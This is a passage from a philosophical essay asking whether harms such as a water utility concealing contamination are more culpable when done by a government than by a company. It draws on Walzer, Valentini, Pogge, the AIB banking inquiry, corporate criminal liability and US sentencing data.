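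Silver and Garofalo place companies in a state of nature even though they have governments over them. They argue that the law stops a competitor from burning down your factory but not from putting you out of business, and that many regulations deliberately encourage competition. They compare this to a government that stages a fight to the death as entertainment, which is unsafe for the fighters even if it has rules.

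Most people who work for a firm can't use this excuse, because the state protects their vital interests even if the firm fails. They can claim unemployment benefits and look for other work. A worker whose boss says "do this or you're fired" may have the separate excuse of duress, but competition between firms is not enough to excuse harm. This argument relies on a reasonably generous welfare state, and Silver and Garofalo accept that it is weaker in very poor communities.

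The remaining candidate is the firm itself, which can claim the excuse only if it is an agent with obligations of its own and has vital interests, such as survival, that matter morally in their own right. Most philosophers who hold corporations responsible deny that they meet this last condition. List, Pettit and Hess, for example, think that a company can do wrong but deny that it has the moral status that would make its survival important for its own sake. Nor can the firm rely on the interests of its shareholders and employees, because their vital interests are not normally at stake.

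Silver and Garofalo don't decide whether firms meet these requirements. They add that even if a firm has no excuse, the rest of us may lack the standing to blame it, because we would probably do the same in its position and because we set up the competitive market and benefit from it. This may be a good reason for some people to keep quiet, but it doesn't make the firm less guilty. It is also a poor reply to people the firm has made ill and who had no say in how the market works.

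### How far the excuse reaches

If every firm under competitive pressure had an excuse, hardly any would be culpable. The philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to avoid this result by excusing only "defensive" violations, which protect a firm from rivals who are already breaking the rules. Heath objected that every competitor regards its own moves as defensive and its rivals' moves as offensive.

Silver and Garofalo propose a more objective test. A firm has an excuse only if behaving well would have put it at a net competitive disadvantage, and only if a reasonable management team could not have found a less wrongful way to avoid that disadvantage. The firm must show both. Monopolies, government-protected firms and firms that have captured their regulators don't qualify. A firm is more likely to have an excuse for avoiding a large continuing cost than for refusing a single payment it could easily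 afford. Heath adds that firms should lobby for rules that would remove the pressure to behave badly, and Silver and Garofalo agree that this would rarely be too expensive.

The test may still be too generous. A firm can be at a disadvantage for years and survive on smaller profits, so a disadvantage doesn't always threaten its vital interests. A stricter test would require a serious risk that the firm would fail.

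A more basic objection is that Hobbes's argument works best for duties that depend on agreement, such as keeping promises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out. If nobody else keeps promises, it may be foolish to keep yours. But a company's duty not to poison people doesn't depend on whether other companies are poisoning them, and the people drinking its polluted water don't threaten it.

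### The Irish bank chairman

In 2015, Dermot Gleeson, the former chairman of Allied Irish Banks (AIB), told a parliamentary inquiry into Ireland's banking crisis that "no bank could stop a bubble". Critics blamed AIB for lending too much to property developers before the 2008 crash. Gleeson argued that if AIB had stopped lending, its competitors would have taken its customers within a week. Silver and Garofalo note that he was not quite admitting wrongdoing or asking to be excused, but his testimony shows how an appeal to competition works in practice.

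Gleeson may well have been right about the competitors, but he compared what AIB did with refusing to make any loans. The bank had less drastic options, such as improving its risk controls while continuing to lend. The Irish Examiner's *Former AIB chairman 'regrets' part in bank decisions* reports that Gleeson also apologised, and admitted that AIB had lent developers too much and relied on inadequate risk systems. The Irish Times' *Banking inquiry* reports that Kieran Bennett, who became the bank's chief credit officer in early 2007, said he was told to "suck it up and get on with it" when he raised problems with its risk controls.

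Eugene Sheehy, AIB's chief executive from 2005 to 2009, was more willing to accept blame. The Journal's *Former AIB chief* reports that he told the inquiry the bank had taken too many risks and that he could have stopped it. Gleeson conceded that a halt to lending would have damaged AIB less than the crash did. That is partly hindsight, and a fair judgment would depend on what a reasonable board could have foreseen. But AIB would still have to show that lending more carefully would have put it out of business, and its executives' testimony suggests that it wouldn't have.

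### Rivalry between states

Hobbes's examples of the state of nature include the two sides in a civil war and nations in their dealings with each other. States have a better claim to his excuse than firms do. No world government reliably protects them from invasion, and a state's defeat can cost its citizens their lives or their freedom. A state doesn't need to show that its survival matters for its own sake, because the people it protects plainly matter.

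To be excused, the state must still have no better way to protect itself. A government that breaks a treaty because it has no other way to stop an invasion may have an excuse, but one that poisons a foreign town to save $10 million does not. Some political realists go further and hold that ethical standards don't apply between states. That would mean states need no excuse because they can never wrong each other, which few victims of an invasion would accept.

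Rivalry with other states is a much weaker excuse when a state harms its own citizens. Citizens live under the state's authority, so they are not in a state of nature relative to it, and Hobbes thought the point of government was to make them secure.

Silver and Garofalo allow that pressure from rivals could excuse a polluting firm, even though the public doesn't threaten the firm. One might argue that a government could likewise be excused if it contaminated a town while making weapons to deter an invader. But a state's survival matters because of its citizens, so the state can't simply trade their vital interests for its own. Instead of offering an excuse, it would have to justify the contamination by arguing that the weapons protected far more people than the contamination hurt, and that there was no cleaner way to make them.

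### Dirty hands

Some philosophers think a politician can be right to do something and still be guilty of it. Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the residents. Walzer thinks he does the right thing and also commits a moral crime, so he has "dirty hands". In a milder example, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss.

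Walzer thinks the problem of dirty hands is most dramatic in politics because politicians rule over us, use violence, and claim to act for us while also serving themselves. He admits that people can get their hands dirty in private life too. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, denies that the problem is political at root. If he is right, company managers could have dirty hands as well.

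Bernard Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), explains what could still be wrong with a justified act. If you break a routine promise to save a drowning child, the person you let down has no complaint once you explain. But people a politician has deceived, bullied or betrayed for a good cause can still justly complain that he wronged them. Williams thinks this is especially likely when a politician violates someone's rights to get good results. Political stakes can be so high that even a small chance of success seems to justify the violation. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, for example, saves ten lives on average, so it might seem to justify killing nine people for certain.

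Williams wants politicians to be reluctant to do such things, because only those who are reluctant to do them when necessary are likely to refuse when they are unnecessary. Reluctance is also some evidence that a politician doesn't disregard the victims. But it is easy to fake, and Walzer distrusts politicians who tell us how much they suffer for their decisions. He would prefer to honour them for the good they do and punish them for the wrong, though he admits that there is usually nobody to punish them.

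Critics think the idea of dirty hands is confused. The philosopher Kai Nielsen argues that choosing the lesser of two evils is right, so a politician who does it may feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists hold that torture is never right, so the politician who orders it is guilty and has no justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Walzer blurs justification and excuse, since a justified act needs no excuse. Walzer later restricted dirty hands to emergencies that threaten the survival of a whole community, which would rule out the deal with the party boss.

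Nielsen is more persuasive about guilt, and Williams about what the victims are owed. If torturing the rebel was the right choice, it is hard to see how the politician can be culpable for making it. But the state may still owe the victim a remedy, such as an apology or compensation. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's similar suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations.

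A government that claims necessity also has to do something about the circumstances that made the harm necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a leader who inherits an unjust war and has to continue it briefly to withdraw safely. The leader's claim of necessity is much less convincing if he or she does nothing to prevent another such war.

### What public office permits

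Thomas Nagel argues in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978) that officials may do some things that private people may not, because public institutions should give more weight to overall results and treat people more impartially. Someone who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery by taking a wallet at gunpoint from someone who earns $100,000. But a government may tax the richer person to pay for the poorer one's health care, because it does so impersonally, through an institution designed to produce such results. Elections and constitutional rights help make its power legitimate.

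This account of justification has limits. Nagel doesn't think good results can justify acts such as torture and massacre. An official's duty to serve one country doesn't remove the ordinary prohibitions on harming others, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to appeals to a politician's special role. Professional duties normally give way to more basic ones in an emergency, as when a doctor breaks a patient's confidence to save someone's life, so it would be odd if a politician's role overrode the basic duty not to torture.

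Nagel also says that an institution's moral defects can partly excuse an official, but this excuse is less plausible the more power and independence the official has. It might apply to a junior clerk in a badly run ministry, but not to the minister.

### Competition and voters as excuses for bad water

Suppose the water company says that it couldn't afford treatment because of competition, while the city says that voters refused to pay higher water charges. The company's excuse fails if it is the only supplier, since Silver and Garofalo deny that excuse to monopolies. It is more plausible if the company has to bid for the contract to run the waterworks against rivals who bid low because they plan to skip treatment.

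Suppose the company wins such a contract, then discovers the contamination, and expects to earn $4 million before treatment costs. It has no savings, so any loss would bankrupt it.

| Option | Cost ($ million) | Company's profit or loss ($ million) | Who drinks the water unwarned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all the water | 10 | −6 | Nobody |
| Warn everyone and give bottled water to those most at risk | 3 | +1 | Nobody |
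| Say nothing | 0 | +4 | Everyone |

Even if the company's survival matters morally, that could excuse only its failure to treat the water. The company could have warned people and stayed in business, so it has no excuse for saying nothing.

The city is not in a state of nature with its voters, and losing an election doesn't threaten a mayor's vital interests. But the mayor might have a justification. If the city could only have paid for water treatment by closing an emergency ward, and closing the ward would have killed more people than the water did, then it may have been right to delay treatment. The mayor would still have to keep looking for other money and share the burden fairly, rather than leave one unpopular district with the worst water.

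None of this would justify hiding the laboratory results. Voters refused to pay a higher bill without having heard about the contamination, so they did not knowingly refuse to prevent illness. Williams observes that a politician's reasons for concealing something are always reasons for concealing it from the electorate. Here the concealment also undermines the city's defence, because officials can't rely on a decision that they prevented voters from making properly.

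If the officials had told the voters and a majority had still refused, that majority might share the blame. But it would have no more right than a company's shareholders to authorise the poisoning of other people. A manager at the city's utility who had no control over its charges, and who warned both the mayor and the public, might well have an excuse. The mayor's excuse would be weaker, because the mayor had more power to find the money.

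In the original story, neither utility told anyone, so both remain culpable whatever pressure they were under. If both had warned the public but not treated the water, the company might have an excuse and the city might have a justification. The company could also have a justification if its bankruptcy would have left the town without water.

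## Is the same harm worse when a government does it?

Both water utilities hid the laboratory results, and neither competition nor the voters gave them an excuse. If one is guiltier, the difference must come from its relationship to the people who drink its water, because the two cases are otherwise matched. One argument for judging the city more harshly rests on a government's authority over its people, and another on its power to use force. Authority and force are different, though people often confuse them. A mugger uses force without having any authority, and a city can betray people who trust it without forcing them to do anything.

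### The argument from authority

Thomas Pogge (1995), in *How should human rights be conceived?*, argues that human rights concern threats that are "in some sense official". In his view, police who beat up demonstrators violate their human rights, while a mugger who beats someone up commits a serious crime but not a human rights violation. Pogge calls what people in authority show when they violate a person's rights "official disrespect". Authorities can also show it through inaction, for example by standing aside while a mob attacks a religious minority.

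Valentini, in *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, gives a reason for treating states differently, though without claiming to defend the whole theory behind it. A state has de facto authority, a socially accepted power to rule people who are expected to obey. It also has sovereignty, which entitles it to freedom from outside interference. (Its legal immunity from lawsuits is a separate matter.) Valentini thinks nothing could justify these privileges unless the state looked after the people under its rule. The argument has four steps:

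- A state claims obedience from its people and freedom from outside interference.
- These privileges are legitimate only if the state protects its people's basic rights.
- A state that harms its people therefore breaks a special duty to them, as well as the ordinary duty not to harm anyone.
- Harming people while breaking a special duty to them is worse than only harming them.

This is a more careful version of the claim that governments betray a trust (premise G4). Valentini compares a private murder with a state's execution of a political protester. Both violate the victim's right to life, but only the state commits what Valentini calls a human rights violation, because its officials were supposed to act for the protester and protect his or her interests. The execution also conveys that the whole community refuses to recognise the victim's most basic claims.

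Valentini also compares, as a "distant" analogy, a parent who fails to provide for a child with a stranger who neglects the same child in the same way. The parent does something worse, because parents have special obligations to their children and have authority over them so that they can meet those obligations.

This comparison works better for neglect than for active harm. A stranger who doesn't feed a hungry child across town may have done little wrong, so nearly all the difference between the stranger and a neglectful parent comes from the parent's special duty. But everyone has a strong duty not to poison children. Poisoning a child is terrible even when a stranger does it, and a parent who does it also betrays the child.

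A government's authority adds most to its culpability when it fails to protect people, and less when it attacks them. Valentini points out that Bill Gates might be able to afford food, shelter and sanitation for a small village in a poor country, yet we wouldn't normally call him a human rights violator for not paying. We probably would condemn the village's own government if it could provide these things but didn't. If Gates and the government each poisoned the village well, the difference in blame would be much smaller.

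Corporations have privileges too, but much smaller ones than governments have. *Corporations and Human Rights Obligations* (Arnold, 2016) describes Wesley Cragg's argument that the law gives corporations their status to promote public goods, so their legitimacy depends on respecting human rights. If privileges create duties, a company that poisons the public has also broken the terms on which it received them. Even so, limited liability helps a company raise money but doesn't oblige anyone to obey the company.

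### Can only officials violate human rights?

In *The Premises and the Context of Global Resources Dividend Argument*, Matei (2016) reports the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan's objection that Pogge simply assumes that only states and their agencies can violate human rights. Matei replies that Pogge singles out institutional violations to examine them and does not mean that no others exist.

In *Institutional Interpretation of Human Rights. Critical Remarks*, Alì (2016) supports the objection with two cases from the philosopher Jesse Tomalty. In Iraq, a father beat his daughter to death because of her affection for a British soldier. Nobody charged him, and the local authorities appeared to support what he did. In Canada, a father beat his daughter to death for refusing to wear the hijab, and prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder. On Pogge's account, only the Iraqi case involves an infringement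 of human rights. That is hard to accept if it means the Canadian girl suffered a lesser wrong.

But official disrespect can add a second culprit without changing the guilt of the first. The two fathers did much the same thing, and neither is less guilty because of how the authorities reacted. In Iraq, the authorities committed a further wrong by condoning the killing. When a state executes a protester, it is both the killer and the authority, so it bears the guilt for both wrongs.

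Eddy (2006), in *On Revaluing the Currency of Human Rights*, gives up the claim that only officials can violate human dignity, because rape and torture plainly do so whether or not the attacker works for the state. Eddy defends the weaker claim that dignity is "especially, though not uniquely, vulnerable to state threats". Suppose the state threatens one woman into silence and the local Mafia does the same to another. Eddy thinks only the first suffers a threat to her dignity, because people presume that a state's acts are legitimate. The state's threat makes her feel that it is right to silence her, whereas nobody treats a threat from the Mafia as a judgement of their worth.

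For Eddy, four things make a state's wrongs a special threat to dignity: its use of force, the presumption that it acts legitimately, the difficulty of leaving it, and its duty to treat everyone under its power with equal concern and respect. A claim to legitimacy is not enough by itself. Eddy gives the example of a member of a George W. Bush fan club who keeps criticising Bush at its dinners until the board threatens to expel her. Like a state, the board claims to be acting properly, but she can criticise Bush elsewhere, and being a person does not entitle her to membership.

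Eddy's account depends partly on how victims reasonably come to feel about their own worth, so it is hard to apply to secret harms. The city told nobody about the contamination, so a resident who falls ill and never learns why has no reason to feel humiliated. Official disrespect can't be worse only because of how it makes people feel, or the city could avoid the extra guilt by keeping its secret. A parent who secretly spends a child's inheritance betrays the child even if the child never finds out. The broken duty better explains the extra wrong, and humiliation is a further harm that some victims also suffer.

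A dictatorship that its people regard as a gang of thieves raises a similar problem. Hardly anyone would take its threats as a moral verdict, and it may not have the social acceptance that de facto authority requires. The argument then seems to imply that a government becomes less guilty of abusing its people once they stop trusting it. To avoid this, one could base the special duty on what a regime claims instead of on what people accept. The dictatorship still claims a state's privileges when it demands obedience and tells other countries to keep out, so it can't disown the duties that come with them.

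The argument from authority has a more serious limit when the victims are foreigners. When a state lets contaminated water flow across its border, it has no authority over the people who drink it and demands nothing of them. It wrongs them, but no more than a company would by doing the same. Nor does the argument give any reason to think that bombing a foreign town is worse when a state does it than when a private militia does, although wars are a large part of what people blame governments for. The argument does apply if the state's army occupies the town and starts giving orders.

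### The argument from force

Critics of government often care less about betrayal than about force (premise G1). In a passage from *The Road to Serfdom* reproduced by the free-market foundation FEE (2015), the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that a millionaire employer has much less power over him than "the smallest bureaucrat" who wields the coercive power of the state and decides how he may live and work. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. He thought that dividing power among many private owners reduces the total, so a planning board would have far more power than all the boards of directors it replaced combined.

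Hayek's comparison assumes that other employers are available and that the official has wide discretion, of the kind a planned economy would need. A clerk who has to follow published rules, and whose decisions people can appeal, may have less power over someone than the only employer in town does.

His claim is about power, not guilt. Greater power lets an agent do more harm, but it doesn't make any particular harm worse. A conclusion about guilt also requires the premise that forcing people to do something is itself wrong without a good justification, which seems right. An official who takes $500 from you by threatening you with prison, for no good reason, does something worse than a company that overcharges you $500 for a service you could have declined. But a loan shark who gets the $500 by threatening to break your legs also uses force. Force makes the harm worse whoever uses it, and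 governments have more opportunities to use it lawfully.

In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that states must follow the same moral rules as private agents. He imagines someone who responds to local crime by locking vandals in his basement, then tells his neighbours to pay for this service or be locked up too. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion. Huemer argues that neither a social contract nor a democratic vote justifies a government in doing much the same.

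Huemer's conclusion is controversial. Nagel's defence of taxation, for example, relies on the idea that an impersonal public institution may do things that a mugger may not. Even if Huemer is right, his argument puts the tax collector and the man with the basement on the same level, so it doesn't show that a given wrong is worse when a state commits it. It would instead show that governments commit many more wrongs than we usually think, because much of what they do every day would count as extortion.

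One argument is that a government's harm is worse because it abuses legitimate authority. But if a state has no more right to rule than a gang does, it has no such authority to abuse. A critic could still say that the state betrays people who believed its claims, as a fraudster does, but companies can betray people in that way too.

Both utilities kept people drinking the contaminated water by hiding what they knew, without forcing anyone to drink it. DuPont didn't threaten its neighbours either, but they couldn't avoid a chemical they didn't know about. A reasonable chance to escape the harm is what matters for the victims, and secrecy or being the only supplier can take that chance away just as force can.

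If the city forbids private wells and fines any household that refuses to connect to the mains, it commits an additional wrong by forcing people to rely on the water that makes them ill. If the company persuaded the city to pass the same rules for the company's benefit, it shares in that wrong.

### Do employers govern their workers?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that a government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish those who disobey, so states are not the only governments. She calls a government private when the people under it have no say in how it runs. By this definition, many American workers live under a private government for much of the day. Their employer can control when they speak and what they wear, and in many cases can dismiss them for things they say or do at home.

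The obvious reply is that workers can leave. Anderson responds that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Valentini considers the objection that a company owes its members less than a state does because they chose to join, and gives two answers. The first is the case of Mario, an Italian who chooses to become a Canadian citizen because he loves Canadian nature. Nobody thinks his choice allows Canada to ignore his human rights. The second is that many factory workers in poor countries don't join voluntarily in any meaningful sense, because their only alternative to a sweatshop is starving.

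Mario's case shows that agreeing to someone's authority doesn't mean giving up protection against its abuse. But an employer normally has less authority to abuse than a state does, especially over workers who can easily leave. A worker who could find a similar job next week has to follow a manager's orders only during working hours, and only for as long as he or she chooses to stay. The usual penalty for disobedience is losing the job, which is much milder than prison.

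Within those limits, the argument from authority applies to employers. Suppose a manager sends a worker to clean a tank, knowing that the fumes inside are toxic. The worker goes in because the manager ordered it, and trusts that the manager has checked that the tank is safe. Harming the worker this way is worse than exposing a passer-by to the same fumes, for much the same reason that it is worse for a state to harm its own people.

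### When a company rules a town

Valentini's main aim is to extend the argument to transnational corporations, large companies that operate in several countries. On this account, states have special duties because they have de facto authority and de facto sovereignty, and a company that has both can acquire the same duties. A company has de facto authority if it makes and enforces the rules that matter most in people's lives, and de facto sovereignty if the local state is too weak to interfere.

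Size alone does not make a company like a government. Valentini notes that in 2009 Walmart and Shell each had revenues larger than the gross domestic product of Portugal or Malaysia. That comparison exaggerates the companies' size, because revenue includes the cost of everything a company buys from others. Even a fair comparison would only measure what the companies can afford, and Bill Gates can afford a great deal without ruling anyone.

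On Valentini's account, a company that harms people must also have authority over them for the harm to be a human rights violation. A mining company in a remote district might have that authority if it owns the houses, the only shop and the waterworks, its guards keep order, the nearest police station is two days away, and no inspector has ever come from the capital. If the company knowingly contaminates the water, the miners have no other source and nobody to complain to. This violates their human rights just as it would if a state did it, on Valentini's account, because the only authority in their lives has treated them as if they didn't count.

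American law once took a similar view of a real company town. In the 1940s, a shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama, including its streets. A court convicted Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, of trespassing because she refused to stop handing out religious literature on a pavement there. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), holding that people in a company town have the same freedoms of speech and religion as people anywhere else.

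The company in Chickasaw had authority but not sovereignty, since a court could overrule it. Valentini requires both before a company has a state's primary responsibility for human rights. She uses authority to explain why the abuse is a special affront to dignity, and sovereignty to explain why other countries should be concerned about it. If so, only authority affects how guilty the company is. A company that rules a town inside a well-run state can therefore also commit the graver wrong, although the state can stop it.

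Valentini thinks such companies should have duties in proportion to their authority, not all the duties of a state. These would normally cover working conditions, the local environment and security, but not schools and housing for the whole district. The duties should be limited because companies have private interests, which make them less suited to a state's work, and because a company that took over all of a state's functions could make it harder for the state ever to develop its own.

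A company also has no duty to provide things if doing so would put it out of business. Valentini does not attach that condition to the duty not to violate rights. The mining company could therefore justify not opening a clinic by showing that it couldn't afford one, but it could not justify poisoning the miners that way.

It is less clear what the company owes to farmers downstream who have never worked for it. Valentini claims that such companies have these duties at least to their local employees. A company might have some authority over its neighbours if it forces them to keep out of its way, for example with armed guards. Otherwise, it wrongs the farmers in the same way as any other polluter would. It does not betray them as it betrays the miners, though they may be just as ill.

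One might object that this penalises companies for investing in the places that most need jobs. Valentini, following the political theorist David Karp, replies that nobody forces a company to operate where it will be the only authority, and that a company that chooses to do so has to accept the duties that come with that position.

### The UN's division of labour

The United Nations has tried to settle what states and companies each owe. Draft norms of 2003 would have obliged companies, within their spheres of influence, to promote and protect human rights as well as respect them. Businesses and governments objected, and the norms never became binding. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), developed under John Ruggie, followed. They give states a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including companies, and give companies a responsibility to avoid infringing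 human rights and to address any harm they are involved in. The Principles are not legally binding either, but Arnold notes that major business organisations, including the International Chamber of Commerce, endorsed them.

This division does not establish which utility is more culpable. States have to respect human rights as well as protect them, so both the city and the company failed to respect the rights of the people they made ill. But states have more duties, so they can fail in more ways. A national government that knew a private company was contaminating a town's water and did nothing would fail in its duty to protect. A rival water company that knew and kept quiet would not have broken its responsibility to respect, unless it was involved in the contamination.

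Philosophers disagree about whether companies have human rights obligations. The business ethicist Florian Wettstein argues in *Multinational Corporations and Global Justice* (2009) that they do. He thinks everyone has such obligations, and that large corporations have primary responsibility for human rights because they have become de facto authorities. According to a passage that Valentini quotes, more and more people spend "well over 75 percent of their active time" under a corporation's direct rule.

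*Should Business Have Human Rights Obligations?* (Hsieh, 2015) argues that we have reason not to assign human rights obligations to businesses or their managers. It treats the ideal of equal status for everyone as central to human rights. *Business Responsibilities for Human Rights* (Hsieh, 2017) adds that we should start from human rights as international practice defines them, with duties that fall mainly on states, rather than from a theory of basic moral rights that anyone can violate.

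Arnold objected that Hsieh's position would leave companies free to discriminate by race, sex or caste and to neglect their workers' safety. Hsieh denies this, arguing that companies can have moral responsibilities to people that are not human rights obligations. Arnold (2017), in *On the Division of Moral Labour for Human Rights*, replies that companies have human rights obligations even if we start from international practice, as Hsieh does, though fewer than states have.

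Much of this dispute makes no difference to guilt. Hsieh and Arnold can agree that the water company did something seriously wrong, and calling it a breach of business ethics doesn't make the company less guilty. Wettstein's point about authority matters more, because having authority could make a company's wrong worse. But his point is more convincing about places like the mining town than about large corporations in general. Someone who spends most of the day working for a company in a well-run country can still turn to courts, inspectors and other employers.

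### Whose authority, over whom?

A harm is worse when whoever causes it has authority over the victim. Governments most often have that authority, but others can have it too. The following cases all involve knowingly poisoning people, and differ only in who does it to whom.

| Who poisons whom | Authority over the victims | Does authority make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| A city poisons its residents | Over much of their lives | Yes |
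| A water company poisons its customers | None | No |
| A company poisons workers who are following its orders | While they are at work | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| A mining company poisons miners in a town it rules | Over most of their lives | Yes, much as for the city |
| A state poisons a town across its border | None | No |
| A state-owned brewery poisons its drinkers | None that matters here | Hardly |

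The state that owns the brewery has authority over the brewery's customers, but the brewery doesn't use that authority to sell them beer. Valentini limits a company's duties to the areas in which it has authority, and it seems reasonable to treat a state's businesses similarly. The city's water utility is quite different from the brewery if the law requires residents to use it, or if they believe the water is safe because a public health officer has certified it. The city's silence was worse the more it relied on its authority to keep people drinking the water.

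So the city in the original story is probably somewhat guiltier than the company. It's hard to say how much guiltier, but the difference is small compared with the wrong that both did, and ordinary differences in knowledge could easily outweigh it. If the company's managers had known about the contamination for ten years and the city's managers for a week, the company would be guiltier, even though it had no authority over anyone who drank the water.

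## Are governments easier to hold to account, and does that affect their guilt?

Critics of corporations, who rarely base their case on authority, argue that the public can vote out a government but has almost no control over a firm (premises C2 and C3). Their opponents reply that customers can leave a firm whenever they like (G2). Both sides are partly right. In a democracy, the public can remove a government more easily than it can remove a company's managers. But victims can usually sue a company more easily than a state, and in many countries courts can convict a company of a crime.

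### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can detect | Who loses | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections (governments) | Harm that voters notice and blame on those in office | Politicians and their parties | Up to several years |
| Courts and constitutional limits (governments) | Unlawful acts that somebody has a right to challenge | The agency, which may have to stop or pay | Days for an emergency order, years for damages |
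| Disclosure laws (governments) | Records that officials kept and cannot lawfully withhold | Nobody directly | Weeks to years |
| Lawsuits (firms) | Harm that victims can trace to the firm | The firm and its insurers | Years, or decades for slow diseases |
| Prosecution (firms) | Crimes that investigators hear of and can prove | The firm, and sometimes its managers | Years |
| Regulators (firms) | What they inspect or the firm reports | The firm, through fines or a lost licence | Days to years |
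| Shareholders (firms) | Threats to profit | Executives | Months |
| Customers who leave (firms) | Harm to themselves that they can see | The firm | At once, if there is another supplier |

None of these would easily catch either water utility, because both hid the laboratory results. Voters can't punish contamination they don't know about, and customers can't avoid it. The city is somewhat more likely to be found out, since a journalist can often demand its records under a freedom of information law that doesn't cover private companies, but regulators tend to be more lenient with public utilities. Voters may do as little to prevent harm to a minority or to foreigners as shareholders do to prevent harm that costs the company nothing.

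Courts can be slow with politicians and companies alike. The Irish Times' *Paris court upholds Sarkozy’s conspiracy conviction, finds him not guilty of corruption* (2026) reports that an appeal court upheld the former French president's conspiracy conviction in November 2026. He had tried to get campaign money from the Libyan dictator Moammar Gadhafi, according to Naharnet's *France ex-president Sarkozy found guilty of seeking Libya financing* (2026). The verdict came nineteen years after the 2007 campaign, about as long as DuPont's victims waited for most of their money. Voters had removed Sarkozy in 2012, long before any court ruled on the matter.

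### Immunity and limited liability

A government can often block a lawsuit that a company would have to answer. In 1946, the United States agreed to let people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but kept its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement. Because of that exception, people in Utah, Nevada and Arizona who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests lost in court. A trial judge ruled for some of them in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987. Political pressure eventually led Congress to apologise and offer compensation in 1990, about thirty years after the last open-air tests in the region.

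States have even more protection in foreign courts. In 1996, English judges refused to let Sulaiman Al-Adsani sue Kuwait, whose agents he accused of torturing him. But in 1999, the House of Lords ruled that Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from extradition on torture charges. The law may therefore let a former ruler stand trial while protecting the state he ruled. However, in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

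Companies have no such immunity, but limited liability means their shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose the water company has paid its shareholders $50 million in dividends over the years and has $30 million left when a court orders it to pay victims $100 million. The victims get at most $30 million, and the shareholders normally keep the dividends. A city that owed the same amount could raise taxes to pay it, unless it was immune or went bankrupt.

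Immunity and limited liability can reduce accountability, but they don't make the original act any less wrong. Immunity can prevent a court from ever deciding whether a state did wrong. Under limited liability, a court can still find the company liable, but the victims may not be able to collect.

### Who can commit a crime?

Courts in many countries can convict companies of crimes. Van Sliedregt (2025) explains in *The Future of International Criminal Justice is Corporate* that some legal systems attribute to the company what particular people in it did and thought, while others look at the organisation's own policies and culture. In Australia, for example, prosecutors can rely on a corporate culture that tolerated the offence. The second approach suits cases like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where no individual seemed guilty enough. Germany doesn't apply its criminal code to companies,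 but it can fine them €10 million or more for administrative offences.

States, by contrast, face no criminal penalties under international law. In the 1970s, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, proposed a category of "international crimes" of states to separate the gravest breaches of international law from ordinary ones, but it dropped the category from its final articles in 2001. The Commission explained that criminal penalties for states had never developed and that even punitive damages were unavailable (International Law Commission, 2001). When Chilean agents assassinated a former Chilean minister in Washington, the agreement to settle the claim ruled out punitive damages, although American law allowed them. The Commission also quoted the Nuremberg tribunal's view that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

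The French lawyer Alain Pellet argues in *Can a State Commit a Crime?* that the law must not treat genocide like the breach of a trade agreement. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do attach extra consequences to a "gross or systematic" violation of the most basic norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but they don't call it a crime.

If the tribunal's argument is about guilt, it would also clear companies, which are as abstract as states, yet national courts convict companies all the time. A better explanation is that no court has the authority over states that national courts have over companies, and that states write the treaties. The Malabo Protocol, an African Union treaty that would let a regional court try companies for international crimes, gives the court jurisdiction over legal persons "with the exception of States". Van Sliedregt notes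 that the treaty needs fifteen ratifications and that Angola became the first country to ratify it in June 2024. Critics of government can fairly complain that states have exempted themselves, but this complaint is about accountability rather than guilt.

The International Criminal Court can try neither companies nor states, because Article 25 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, limits its jurisdiction to natural persons, meaning human beings. Scheffer (2016) points out in *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute* that the court can try company officers, but that trying a company would require complex amendments to the treaty. Some governments had wanted the court to cover companies, because a convicted company would be more likely to have money to compensate victims.

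The difference also matters less for cities than for states. The definition of an organisation in US federal sentencing rules includes local governments, so the city, like the water company, could in principle stand trial.

### How often do prosecutors convict companies?

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports 110 cases in the federal courts in fiscal year 2025, of which 37 per cent were environmental crimes and 23 per cent were fraud. The number varies a good deal from year to year. The Commission's *Number of Sentenced Organizations over Time* reports 132 in 2016 and 80 in 2024. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* describes the 2024 figure as the lowest in three decades.

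Two-thirds of the organisations sentenced in 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7 per cent, about eight, were publicly traded corporations. The median fine was $500,000, but a few huge fines raised the average to $38 million. These figures leave out deals in which prosecutors agree to drop or postpone charges, so they understate how often large companies are penalised.

In 62 per cent of the cases, prosecutors charged at least one related individual separately from the company. Of the individuals charged, 46 per cent were owners, board members, managers or supervisors.

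Companies seldom turn themselves in. In a summary of an earlier Sentencing Commission report, The Federal Docket says that only 1.5 per cent of convicted organisations earned the full reduction for reporting a crime before the government began investigating, cooperating and accepting responsibility. Companies that come forward may avoid conviction altogether, so the true share of offending companies that report themselves is probably higher. Even so, the claim in C3 that firms are hardly accountable goes too far, because the law can hold a firm to account once the authorities find out what it did.

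### Famine and the free press

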